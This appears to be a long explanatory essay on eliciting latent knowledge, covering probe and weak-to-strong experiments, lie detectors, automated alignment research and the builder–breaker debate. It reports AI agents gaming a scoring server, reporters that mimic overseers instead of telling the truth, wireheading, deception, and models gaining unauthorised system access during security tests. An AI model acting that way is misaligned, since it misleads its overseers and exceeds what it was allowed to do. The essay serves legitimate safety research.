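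The researchers trained probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The training data therefore contained no hard questions and no cases in which the model answered falsely. The score was the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

| Training labels | Test questions | Average score |
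|---|---|---|
| Bob's false answers | Bob's hard questions | 0.53 |
| Right answers to Alice's easy questions (best method) | Bob's hard questions | 0.79 |
| Right answers to Alice's questions | Alice's hard questions | 0.87 |

The best method recovered about three-quarters of the difference between the bottom and top scores ((0.79 − 0.53) ÷ (0.87 − 0.53)), and the proportion was larger for more capable models. CCS recovered 54% when it used Alice's easy questions but only 15% when it used all the data. This drop removed the main attraction of a method that needs no labels.

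A probe could have fitted the training examples in at least two ways, by following the truth or by following whatever the model was about to output, because the two are the same for Alice. Probes on the middle layers usually followed the truth, but those on later layers sometimes copied the model's false output, as a dishonest reporter would. Mallen and colleagues mostly avoided such probes by using the earliest layer whose probe performed almost as well as the best one on the training distribution.

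That reporter was not a human simulator, however, because Alice's labels were right even for hard questions. A probe that had learned to simulate Alice would have scored perfectly. The experiment shows that a probe can follow the truth when the model's output is false, but it did not test cases where the labeller would be wrong.

The researchers also ensured that the models had the knowledge to be found by training them to give the right answers for Alice. But ARC's predictor learns only to predict video, and isn't trained to represent the diamond in a way that a simple probe can read.

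### Learning from a weaker teacher

Mistakes in the labels also favour the human simulator. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) measured how much damage such mistakes do, using a small model in place of people and a large one in place of a future AI that understands more than people do.

1. They trained the small model on the right answers and used it to label new examples, including those it got wrong.
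2. They trained the large model on these labels.
3. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on the right answers.

They then calculated how much of the gap between the small model and the comparison copy the large model had closed. If the small model scores 60%, the comparison copy 90% and the large model 75%, the large model has closed half the gap. A large model that perfectly imitated its teacher, the small model, would close none of it. With unlimited data, a large model trained simply to fit its teacher's labels should imitate it perfectly, but with the limited data in the experiments, the large models almost always did better than their teachers.

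| Task | Gap recovered by ordinary training | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding confidence raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap in size |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, over 40% for some small gaps in size | Training a chain of intermediate models helped, especially for larger students |
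| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 10% | Training on the answers first, without the preferences, added 10–20 percentage points |

The reward for confidence is a regulariser that encourages the student to make confident predictions even when they contradict the labels. In the worst case this would not help, because a human simulator can predict with complete confidence what its teacher would say. In practice it greatly reduced how often the student copied mistakes on the language tasks.

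The students did copy some mistakes. If a teacher labels 70 of 100 examples correctly and the student agrees with it on 85, at least 15 of those agreements must be on examples the teacher got wrong. In every type of task, Burns and colleagues found that students agreed with the teacher more often than the teacher was right, often by a noticeable margin. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose at first, then fell before it had gone through the data once. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that moment required the right answers.

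Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones. This is encouraging, because one might expect a more capable student to learn its teacher's habits better. The trend also ran opposite to the one in ARC's argument about complexity, where a larger predictor makes the human simulator more attractive.

Burns and colleagues warn that their setup may make the problem look easier than it is. Language models are trained to predict human writing but get no similar training in predicting small language models, so a human simulator could be much easier to learn than a simulator of the small model. The large models' original training also probably included material similar to the test questions, and knowledge that no human has written down may be harder to extract. To address this second problem, the team used an old image classifier to teach a vision model whose original training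 had included no labels. The vision model still did much better than the classifier.

Two later papers examine when weak supervision fails. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) reports that a good teacher cannot make up for original training that left the student with poorly suited internal structure. This is roughly the situation ARC feared when it described ontology mismatch. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) uses four training methods and two datasets of human preferences to examine students that are confidently wrong about examples in the teacher's blind spots. The results suggest that variation in the student's predictions could give early warning of such failures. Hidden tampering in the SmartVault is such a blind spot, but the human simulator's answers about it might show no such variation.

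### Secrets and lie detectors

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a model to describe a secret word without saying it, as in the game Taboo. The word never appeared in the training data or the prompt. They recovered it both by questioning the model and by examining its activations. They call this a proof of concept and recommend trying more complex models. Because they did not train a reporter on people's answers, a human simulator could not have arisen. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) proposes studying models that already withhold information because of censorship, so that researchers do not have to plant a secret themselves.

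Other researchers train models to report on themselves. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes introspection adapters, which train a model to report behaviours it picked up in fine-tuning. The adapters also work on models fine-tuned in very different ways. *Split Personality Training* (2026) gives a model an alternative persona with direct access to the same internal states. These methods could be very useful for discovering hidden behaviour, but to train and test them, researchers need cases where they already know what the model is hiding.

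*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) starts from ARC's two reporters. During training, the model learns how answers vary with the quality of the oversight. In use, it has to answer as it would for an ideal evaluator, which was never present in training. A breaker could offer as a counterexample the patient observer from the SmartVault's second round, who would still miss an attack that falls outside human concepts. The strategy works only if the model represents an ideal evaluator as having knowledge that no real evaluator has.

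Lie detection has produced the most conflicting results. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes can effectively detect sabotage and catch deception that a model does not put into words. The probes read six layers between 30% and 90% of the way through the model and learn from transcripts that researchers labelled as true or false. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests eight earlier probes on characters who contradict the facts and reports failures caused by role-play and misleading correlations. One of the eight had learned from 129,776 responses, so a shortage of examples probably does not fully explain the failures.

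Role-play raises the same problem as Alice's opinions did. A model that plays someone with false beliefs has to represent those beliefs, and a probe may confuse them with the model's own. According to *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), detectors tested on an earlier collection, Liars' Bench, often failed on types of lie they had not been trained on, particularly when the lie could not be detected from the transcript alone. People most need a detector in those cases, because a careful reader can catch the other lies.

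### Handing the problem to AI researchers

In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic used nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 as AI agents to work on the weak-to-strong problem, as described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The teacher model had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. The task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer.

| | Time | Gap recovered |
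|---|---|---|
| Two human researchers tuning four earlier methods | 7 days | 23% |
| Nine AI agents | 5 days (800 hours of work in total) | 97% |

The agents' work cost about $18,000. Their best method also worked on mathematics and coding, while another worked on mathematics but not coding. One of their methods used CCS to decide which of the teacher's labels to trust and recovered 93%. The search for a truth-like pattern was therefore useful as part of a larger method, even though it was unreliable on its own.

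The result did not carry over to a much larger model. When the team tried one of the agents' best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training system, accuracy rose by only half a percentage point, which could have been due to chance. Wen and colleagues suspect that they had not found a good way to extract the model's preferences, and do not regard this as a fundamental limit.

The agents could not see the right answers, but a server that had them would score the agents' predictions as often as they liked. The agents used these scores to search for methods that did well, and sometimes to cheat. On the mathematics task, for example, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct, so they could score well without using the teacher's labels or the student's knowledge. Limiting submissions prevented such tricks only when the limit was very strict, at around ten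 over hundreds of hours.

An owner of a SmartVault has no such server. If nobody knows whether the diamond is in the room, nobody can tell the agents which of their methods reports it correctly. The agents might develop a method on questions with known answers and then apply it to the vault, but this again assumes that honesty carries over from easier questions to harder ones. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten alignment failures that researchers can measure with benchmarks or auditing tools, and it similarly acknowledges that its results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

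### What feedback alone cannot guarantee

While experimenters were testing how often these methods work, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned the breaker's argument into a theorem. Their example is an AI that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. The reports don't mention sunshine, so the developers can't directly check answers about it and can only reward answers according to what they observe.

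An honest AI gives its best estimate of the sunshine, while the equivalent of a human simulator predicts which answer the developers' evaluation would accept. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy that relies on feedback and depends only on the AI's behavior can guarantee an honest AI, even when all the training feedback is correct.

The theorem supports the breaker's verdict in the first round, but it applies to the experiments only in a limited way. It covers strategies that depend only on behaviour, whereas a probe reads activations and a regulariser can penalise a reporter's internal workings. It also rules out only a guarantee of success. The theorem assumes that training has no preference between AIs that perform equally well, but gradient descent usually favours some functions over others. If it strongly favoured honest reporters, the strategy could work almost every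 time without contradicting the theorem.

### What a convincing test would need

ARC's counterexample concerns questions that nobody can answer, but experimenters have to know the right answers to score a method. They can still run a test as long as the people who write the labels don't know the answers and nobody uses the answers to train the model or choose the method.

The existing experiments do not fully meet this standard. Mallen and colleagues trained their models on the right answers before searching the models for those answers. In the CCS experiments, a probe could separate true statements from false ones without showing which group was true, so the researchers scored it using whichever labeling gave the higher accuracy. The OpenAI team checked its methods against the right answers many times during development, although it kept its largest model and about half of the language tasks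 for later. The AI agents at Anthropic received a score after every submission.

A stricter test might use medical images. Suppose a model learns to predict patients' later scans from their earlier ones. Doctors label the early scans "healthy" or "ill", but they always miss one form of a disease, which surgeons discover months later. Researchers train a reporter on the doctors' labels, then ask it about patients with the missed form.

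| | Doctors' label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Patients with the missed form | "Healthy" | "Ill" | "Healthy" |

As in the SmartVault example, the researchers would have to leave the second group out of training, or the labels would favour the human simulator. The test would also have to meet several other conditions.

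- The model correctly forecasts the tumours that appear later, which is good evidence that it has the relevant knowledge.
- It has read enough medical reports to predict what doctors would say, so the human simulator is easy to learn.
- Nothing it has read describes the missed form, so it cannot simply repeat what another doctor wrote.
- The researchers settle on a method before they see the surgeons' findings.
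- They repeat the test with larger models, since ARC expects the direct translator to become more complicated as the predictor grows.

Even this test would involve a disease that doctors can understand once somebody points it out. An AI that thinks in concepts people lack would be a harder case, and it is difficult to see how anyone could score its answers. Researchers could get closer to that case by using labellers who know less and less, such as the primary-school pupils the OpenAI team suggests as teachers for its strongest models. They would still have to assume that the trend continues beyond what the best-informed experimenters know.

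### What success would change

The more hopeful reading of the evidence is that the rejected strategy already works well enough to be worth using. Probes recovered most of the available knowledge from models that gave false answers, and larger student models copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes. Simple changes often produced large improvements. Mallen and colleagues add that a probe no more accurate than existing sources can still be useful if it makes different mistakes. A developer who combines several imperfect checks may not need any of them to work in the worst case.

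The more cautious reading is that nobody has tested the feared case. In these experiments, either the labeller was always right or the teacher was a small model that the student had little practice predicting. Ordinary training recovered only about 10% of the gap in predicting people's preferences, the task closest to the way companies train chatbots. Even the best probe on Bob's hard questions ranked a false statement above a true one about 21% of the time. That error rate would be dangerous if the probe were the only check on a plan that had to work on the first try.

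The cautious reading is the better guide to whether people can rely on these methods when they cannot check the answers. The hopeful reading is still a good reason to keep developing the methods, and to use them alongside other checks while mistakes can be reversed.

If reporters passed the medical test repeatedly, the breaker's scenario would look less likely for models of that kind, but it would still be possible, so by ARC's rules it would still defeat the strategy. To rule it out, the builder would need to explain why the reporters passed. For example, researchers might find that training always reaches a direct translator before a human simulator because the translator can reuse a signal already in the model, while the simulator needs a new one. If that explanation also held for larger models and unfamiliar concepts, the builder could challenge the scenario as implausible.

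A failure would be easier to interpret. If the model correctly forecast the tumours while its reporter called the patients healthy, and the reporter's other answers also matched the doctors' mistakes, the reporter would be a real example of a human simulator. A builder could then no longer dismiss human simulators as hypothetical, though one case would not show how common they are.

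## Does the method reject plans that would work?

Under ARC's rules, one consistent failure scenario is enough to reject a training strategy, even if the strategy has passed every test anyone could run. Breakers will therefore presumably reject some strategies that would have worked. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, raised this objection in the comments on *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (Demski, 2022). Abram Demski, also an alignment researcher, defends the game in that essay and describes a gentler version of it.

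### Rewarding an agent for approaching diamonds

Turner imagines a network that has already learned a great deal by predicting data and imitating behaviour. Engineers then train it by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to a reward. They reward it for approaching diamonds but not other objects.

A breaker objects that the agent may learn to pursue the reward signal itself. While the engineers control the signal, an agent that wants diamonds and an agent that wants reward both walk towards the diamonds, so the rewards don't favor one over the other. Later, the second agent might take control of the signal and reward itself, which researchers call wireheading. Demski puts the human simulator in the same class of counterexample. Feedback that fits the lesson people mean to teach will also fit an exact model of how they produce the feedback.

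Turner doubts that the agent would learn this. He conjectures that the network starts out knowing about training in general but has no detailed model of its own training. If the first rewards strengthen circuits that use its concept of a diamond, the agent will soon collect most of the available reward, and later training will do little to build a circuit that tracks the reward process. In a made-up example where seeking diamonds already earns 98 of every 100 possible rewards, a new circuit could add at most 2.

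He admits that this argument may fail. But he objects that, in his experience, researchers then conclude that basic reinforcement learning obviously won't work, instead of asking which training conditions would make the breaker's claim true or false. People could study that question now by finding the concepts that drive the network's decisions before reinforcement learning begins, then tracking which of them the rewards strengthen.

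Demski's essay gives an example of the alternative. An agent that receives feedback only on its present situation can never learn that tampering with its reward is bad, because its reward is high whenever the tampering works. Everitt and colleagues proposed that people also give feedback on imagined situations, so that they could describe the tampering in advance and give it a low score. The breaker replies that the agent might then manipulate whoever judges the imagined situations, so the builder needs another scheme.

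Each scheme of this kind assumes the previous danger is real. Turner fears that researchers who keep building such schemes will end up in a "tiny and contorted part of solution-space", out of touch with the real problem. The simple plan they abandoned at the start may have been the most promising.

### Demski's replies

Demski had already warned in his essay against reading a breaker's claims as predictions. A breaker who raises wireheading claims only that rewards cannot rule it out, though someone new to the field could easily think alignment researchers are sure that reinforcement learning produces it. If a builder proposed a plan that relied on wireheading, the breaker would ask what happens when the agent doesn't wirehead, and Demski thinks that plan would be about as doomed as one that relied on the agent not wireheading. Turner reasonably asked whether the two failures were really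 equally probable, though the answer would make no difference under ARC's rules.

Demski also thought Turner had overlooked that the builder can reply. He compares research to exploring a branching set of possibilities. Researchers guess how promising each branch is, examine some more closely, and return to neglected ones when they get stuck. A counterexample lowers the estimate for a branch but doesn't rule it out. Turner's argument about the first rewards is the sort of answer a builder should give, and when a breaker uncovers a testable assumption, the builder can respond by testing it. If players treat every counterexample as decisive, Demski would blame the way they play.

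This is a better defense of Demski's version of the game than of ARC's, because in ARC's version a strategy would still fail if an experiment showed only that the scenario was rare.

Demski was less hopeful about what such experiments would show. He admitted to a bias against them because he didn't see how to generalise confidently from current models to highly capable ones. He compared such generalisation to guessing the terrain beyond the next hill by checking only this side.

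He was specifically worried that a very large network may contain, before any training, small subnetworks that already behave in many different ways. One might pursue diamonds and another reward. Turner's argument assumes that the diamond subnetwork forms first, after which the reward subnetwork would add nothing. If both exist from the start, training has to select between them, and the rewards alone don't favor the diamond subnetwork.

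Turner replied that training changes a network in whichever direction reduces the loss fastest, and he expected this to favour simple features over a model of the training process. Those early features influence everything the network learns later. He accepted that the agent might eventually model its training and even deceive people, but said this would not happen right away.

Turner also thought Demski's argument proved too much. It could be made against any loss function, even a perfect one, because a subnetwork might model the training process and care only about its score, so it would imply that no loss function is safe. Another reader suggested that this might be the cleanest explanation of why alignment is hard. Demski had said he expects people to need loss functions that depend on the network's internals and not only its outputs, so he may have been closer to accepting the conclusion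 than Turner supposed.

Turner and Demski also discussed an agent that acquires both motives. Turner thought this would be acceptable, since an agent can value several things. Demski answered that it depends on how the agent combines its motives, and gave an example with two options.

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Value according to the first motive | 1 | 2 |
| Value according to the second motive | 2 | 1 |

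Suppose an agent gives its first motive a weight of 51% and its second 49%. Option A is then worth (0.51 × 1) + (0.49 × 2) = 1.49, and option B is worth (0.51 × 2) + (0.49 × 1) = 1.51. An agent that maximises the weighted total always chooses B, even though the weights are almost equal. An agent that bargains between its motives would flip a coin. If one motive is reward and the other is diamonds, the maximising agent might neglect diamonds completely. Turner expected trained agents to prefer plans that satisfy several motives at once, but Demski was not convinced that they would do so by default.

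### Where the two agreed

Demski suggested that Turner's whole point might be that the game focuses on arguments, even though experiments can resolve some of the uncertainty. Turner agreed that this was most of his point. He then wrote a short imaginary round in which the builder defends reward training as fairly low-risk, and the breaker asks which kind of algorithm the builder has in mind, then brings up the subnetwork that pursues reward. Turner said a game played like this seemed productive. He had been criticising the game as he imperfectly remembered it, and had not distinguished that from the ideal version.

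Demski said he would change his mind, and regard the problem of deceptive agents as basically solved, if researchers had a measure of simplicity that they had good reason to think excluded networks that model their own training. He doubted that the obvious measures would do this. The shortest program that fits a lot of data about the universe may well contain a model of the universe, and a small circuit that performs a complex task probably models the world too, because it is too small to store all the answers. He said nobody had yet made this kind of argument from simplicity work, despite trying, but the direction was not obviously wrong.

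The disagreement about method became a fairly precise question about neural networks. Demski thinks the game naturally moves towards more detailed arguments, and this exchange did, but it did so because Turner refused to abandon his plan at the first counterexample.

### A cooperative, probabilistic version

Demski prefers to think of builder–breaker as a cooperative game in which both players want a plan that avoids catastrophe. The breaker is mainly responsible for making sure they don't accept a plan that would fail, and the builder for making sure they don't reject one that would work. A good breaker looks for counterexamples that rule out many similar plans at once. If the breaker can find only a fiddly technical objection, that usually suggests the informal plan is plausible and needs more detail.

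The players can also drop the worst-case standard. The builder then argues that a plan will probably work and lists the assumptions behind this claim. The breaker can show that an assumption is less likely than it seemed, or describe a case in which every assumption holds and the plan still fails. If the builder thinks a counterexample is improbable, she has to add an explicit assumption that makes it improbable.

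For example, a builder assumes that at least one of several coins will land heads, and the breaker replies that they might all land tails. With ten coins the chance of that is 1 in 1,024, which might be too high if the result would be a catastrophe, but with billions of coins it is negligible. Demski adds that an improbable counterexample may be one of many similar ones, which together could be too likely to ignore.

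This version is still demanding. Suppose a plan depends on ten independent assumptions, each with a 90% chance of being true. The chance that all ten hold is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

or about 35%. For a 90% chance overall, each assumption would need a probability of about 99%. The result also depends heavily on independence. If the assumptions always hold or fail together, the chance is 90%. If each fails in a different tenth of the possible cases, it is zero. And even where an assumption fails, the plan might work for some reason the builder had not thought of. A breaker who defeats an argument for a plan has not shown that the plan itself would fail.

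Demski would also like plans to have a safety margin, which he defines as the number of assumptions that can fail without ruining the case for safety. In his example, three arguments each rely on a different pair of three assumptions, so if any one assumption fails, one argument still holds. If each assumption has an independent 90% chance of being true, a single argument holds 81% of the time, but at least one of the three holds 97.2% of the time. He warns that people could inflate the margin by lowering their standards, and claim a margin of six when none of their arguments is conclusive.

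A reader of *My research methodology* had proposed a similar change to Christiano. The reader thought alignment researchers were far too reluctant to add assumptions about the world, and asked whether a builder could assume that an AI's predictive model was unlikely to make certain errors. Simulations and real experiments could then support the assumption. That would give experiments a role in the game itself, whereas Christiano mostly kept them for later.

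### The cost of a wrong rejection

Turner distinguishes choosing a plan to use from choosing one to study. People who had to use a plan tomorrow should add up the probabilities as they stand, but if they have time to learn more, they need not treat their present uncertainty as fixed.

Suppose a plan has a 60% chance of working and a 40% chance of failing. Nobody should use it untested on an AI that could do irreversible harm. But it may be well worth studying, because an experiment could give researchers a much better idea of whether to continue. Say the experiment would give a good result for 90% of plans that work and for only 10% of plans that don't. The chance of a good result is (0.6 × 0.9) + (0.4 × 0.1) = 0.58. A good result would raise the plan's chance of working to 0.54 ÷ 0.58, or about 93%, and a bad result would lower it to about 14%.

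Demski's doubt about the next hill implies that such an experiment may be a much weaker test than it looks. Some bad plans will pass because they fail only in AIs more capable than any researchers can test.

| Share of bad plans that pass the experiment | Chance that a plan works after passing |
|---|---|
| 10% | 93% |
| 60% | 69% |
| 90% | 60% |

In the last row, good and bad plans pass equally often, so the experiment provides no information. Turner and Demski disagree mainly about which row describes today's experiments, and neither gave a number.

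Rejecting a plan on paper does little harm if researchers are willing to come back to it. It does more harm if they spend years on the schemes that replaced it. It could also be dangerous if developers are going to build a powerful AI anyway. If the 60% plan is the best available and ordinary training has a 30% chance of turning out well, discarding the plan in favor of ordinary training halves the chance of success. Demski says that someone forced to choose immediately should ideally build nothing. He compares them to a person with no training who has one day to design a bridge, and who should probably not deliver a design. But he adds the condition "if that's an option", and developers in a race may decide that building nothing is not an option.

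### Can the breaker always win?

Another criticism is that no builder could ever win. Rohin Shah raised it with Christiano by writing a story of failure that seems to fit any strategy.

1. Engineers train a model to do some task with some alignment method.
2. They fail to consider a circumstance that might arise.
3. The model learns a rule of thumb that works in every circumstance they did consider, but fails in this one.
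4. The circumstance arises, and the model does something unsafe.

Shah conceded that he could not usually fill in the details, especially against people whose AI assistants could think of anything he could. But he thought the story met Christiano's standard of plausibility, because surely some way of filling in the details was consistent with what people know.

Christiano replied that, as usual, a story has to describe in detail how something bad happens. He would then try to refute the story, perhaps by showing that some other model would do even better on the training data or be easier for training to reach, so the dangerous model would never have appeared.

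This gives the builder a real opportunity, which Turner tries to use in the argument about diamonds. It also makes the charge that the method rejects workable plans less serious, since a breaker who can only repeat that nobody controls what a model learns has not fully described how the plan fails. But players still have to judge how much detail is enough, and a breaker who settles for little detail in her own stories could win almost every time.

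### Learning to object

In a related complaint about newcomers, one participant in a discussion of how to train alignment researchers imagined Alice, who studies ELK for a few months, correctly realises she is making no progress, and moves to technical work on governance. Bob works on debate, produces some small results and feels he is making progress. In the story, Alice understands the problem better than Bob does.

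Another participant called this massively overconfident, because the theoretical objections to ELK and debate do not rule out a patchwork of partial solutions. For instance, no known method efficiently finds the shortest route for every possible set of cities, but efficient methods exist for some restricted classes of the problem. This participant thought people often decide that trial and error is hopeless because they stopped at the first apparent obstacle. If every newcomer stopped there, nobody would find out which objections hold in practice. The experiments on honesty in language models would not exist if everyone had accepted the breaker's first answer to the SmartVault.

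The same critic considers builder–breaker an important skill and wants more people to learn it, but thinks the field most lacks people who can turn a breaker's move into an experiment on a leading language model. Turner and Demski agreed on nearly the same point. This does not show that Alice was wrong to change direction, since finding a convincing counterexample in an afternoon may spare her months of work. If she made a mistake, it was treating a worst-case failure as a prediction about the networks people actually train.

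### Yudkowsky's complaint

Eliezer Yudkowsky, by contrast, criticised Christiano for being too optimistic. In *My research methodology*, Christiano called egregious misalignment an extreme and somewhat strange failure that people should be able to avoid however the facts turn out. Yudkowsky found this a bizarre description of something they both regarded as the default result of optimising for almost anything.

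Yudkowsky worried that a reader at an AI company who knew little about the field might conclude that training a giant model to produce highly rated outputs was safe, and that only some unusual extra piece of code could make it turn against people. He thought Christiano was assuming, without saying so, safeguards that nobody had invented. Bad software is also insecure by default, but programmers know what secure code looks like, whereas nobody could yet write even a skeleton of the code that would stop a model from turning against people.

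Another reader defended Christiano by pointing out that most possible bridge designs would collapse, yet anyone betting that newly finished bridges will stand would almost always win. The failure of most possible designs may therefore be weak evidence about the designs people choose. The reply was that this works only because somebody knows how to sketch a bridge that stands.

Christiano replied that his comparison with malicious software came from an intuition that such a failure is avoidable even if it is the default. When a reader objected that sitting on a live grenade is also an avoidable mistake, he answered that he meant avoidable while still running the AI. He added that his intuition did not seem to depend on detailed facts about networks, so perhaps the existence of a solution didn't either.

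Yudkowsky objects more to Christiano's wording than to the game, and he wasn't asking breakers to be gentler, but his complaint matters to Turner's case. If catastrophe is the default, a plan that fails every serious attack probably deserves little credit, and breakers will rarely reject a plan that would have worked. If most failures require an unusual combination of circumstances, breakers may often reject such plans. A counterexample shows only that a failure is possible, so every result in the ELK report is compatible with both views.

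### Ten failures that people can measure

The best recent evidence for Turner's preference for experiments comes from Anthropic's paper *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, published in August 2026. Researchers asked AI agents to repair ten faults in other models, including deception, reward hacking, power seeking and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's false belief).

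Five agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour, and received scores on three to five benchmarks. They then shared the results and tried again. A separate program rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

Each benchmark score measured how much of the gap between a model's starting performance and a perfect result a method had closed. A method that raised a model from 0.4 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect, would score 50%. The researchers combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, which made it harder to succeed by exploiting one test. A method that scored 90% on two benchmarks and zero on a third would get zero overall, although its ordinary average would be 60%.

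For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further testing worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced the faults in nearly all simulated conversations where another AI tried to provoke them. But when the agents optimised for a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

A breaker could reasonably have predicted that simple training would teach models to pass particular tests, and that the gains would disappear on larger models. Rejecting the methods for those reasons would have been a mistake, at least for these faults and model sizes. The agents also mostly used familiar techniques. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own better answers. Their methods became more complicated during each run, but among methods from the same stage, the more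 complicated ones scored little better or worse. This fits Turner's suspicion that the contorted schemes may be unnecessary.

The comparison with people is weaker evidence. Twenty-eight safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven faults that the researchers tackled. But the researchers could not see results and revise their ideas, while the agents made roughly 150 scored attempts per fault. Picking the highest of 150 noisy scores also exaggerates how good the winner is. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents covered 85% of the distance to a perfect score, while the human proposals averaged 20%. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. The study suggests that trying, measuring and revising beats a single idea on paper when a reliable score exists, but it was not designed to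 test whether paper arguments help when there is no such score.

The researchers leave out eliciting latent knowledge because it is hard to supervise. Their benchmark for deception works only because someone already knows the right answer, and in the SmartVault case nobody does. They also list faults that are too new or too rare to have a benchmark, and say they did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further reinforcement learning.

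The first version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, said that an objective benchmark, rather than a fallible human, determined whether a repair worked. The later, more cautious version drops "reliably" from the title and "objective" from that sentence. Benchmarks are fallible too, because people choose them and can choose ones that miss what they care about.

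That is the central concern of Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, they ask what could go wrong if AI agents that are not trying to sabotage anything do most of the research on aligning their successors. In most fields, they say, later experiments reveal earlier mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea. With alignment, an overconfident safety assessment could lead people to deploy a dangerous AI before anyone finds the mistake.

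Bowkis and colleagues expect the mistakes of AI agents to be unusually hard to catch. Training rewards the agents for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. The agents may also make errors that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested.

They also warn that individually correct results can add up to a wrong conclusion if they share an assumption. In the example of the plan with a 60% chance of working, one good experiment raised that chance to 93%. A second, independent experiment of the same quality would raise it to about 99%. But even a thousand experiments that always missed the same failures as the first would leave it at 93%, though they would look like overwhelming evidence.

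The August study is partly protected against this because it used several benchmarks, a hidden benchmark and a different kind of audit. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result. The researchers note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

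They also tried something closer to the situation Demski worries about, in which a weaker AI helps to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not gone through most of its alignment training. The resulting model closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score, compared with 72% for the released model. This is more encouraging than Anthropic's experiment in April, when a method that had worked on small models made no significant difference to Claude Sonnet 4. But Sonnet 5 was only slightly weaker than Opus 4.8, scoring 156 against 158 on a general index of ability.

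A model with a good audit score may also still have serious faults. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic attributes these to poor operational security and two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had described both problems in earlier reports on its models but had not removed them. The damage was limited, so the company could still investigate and change its practices.
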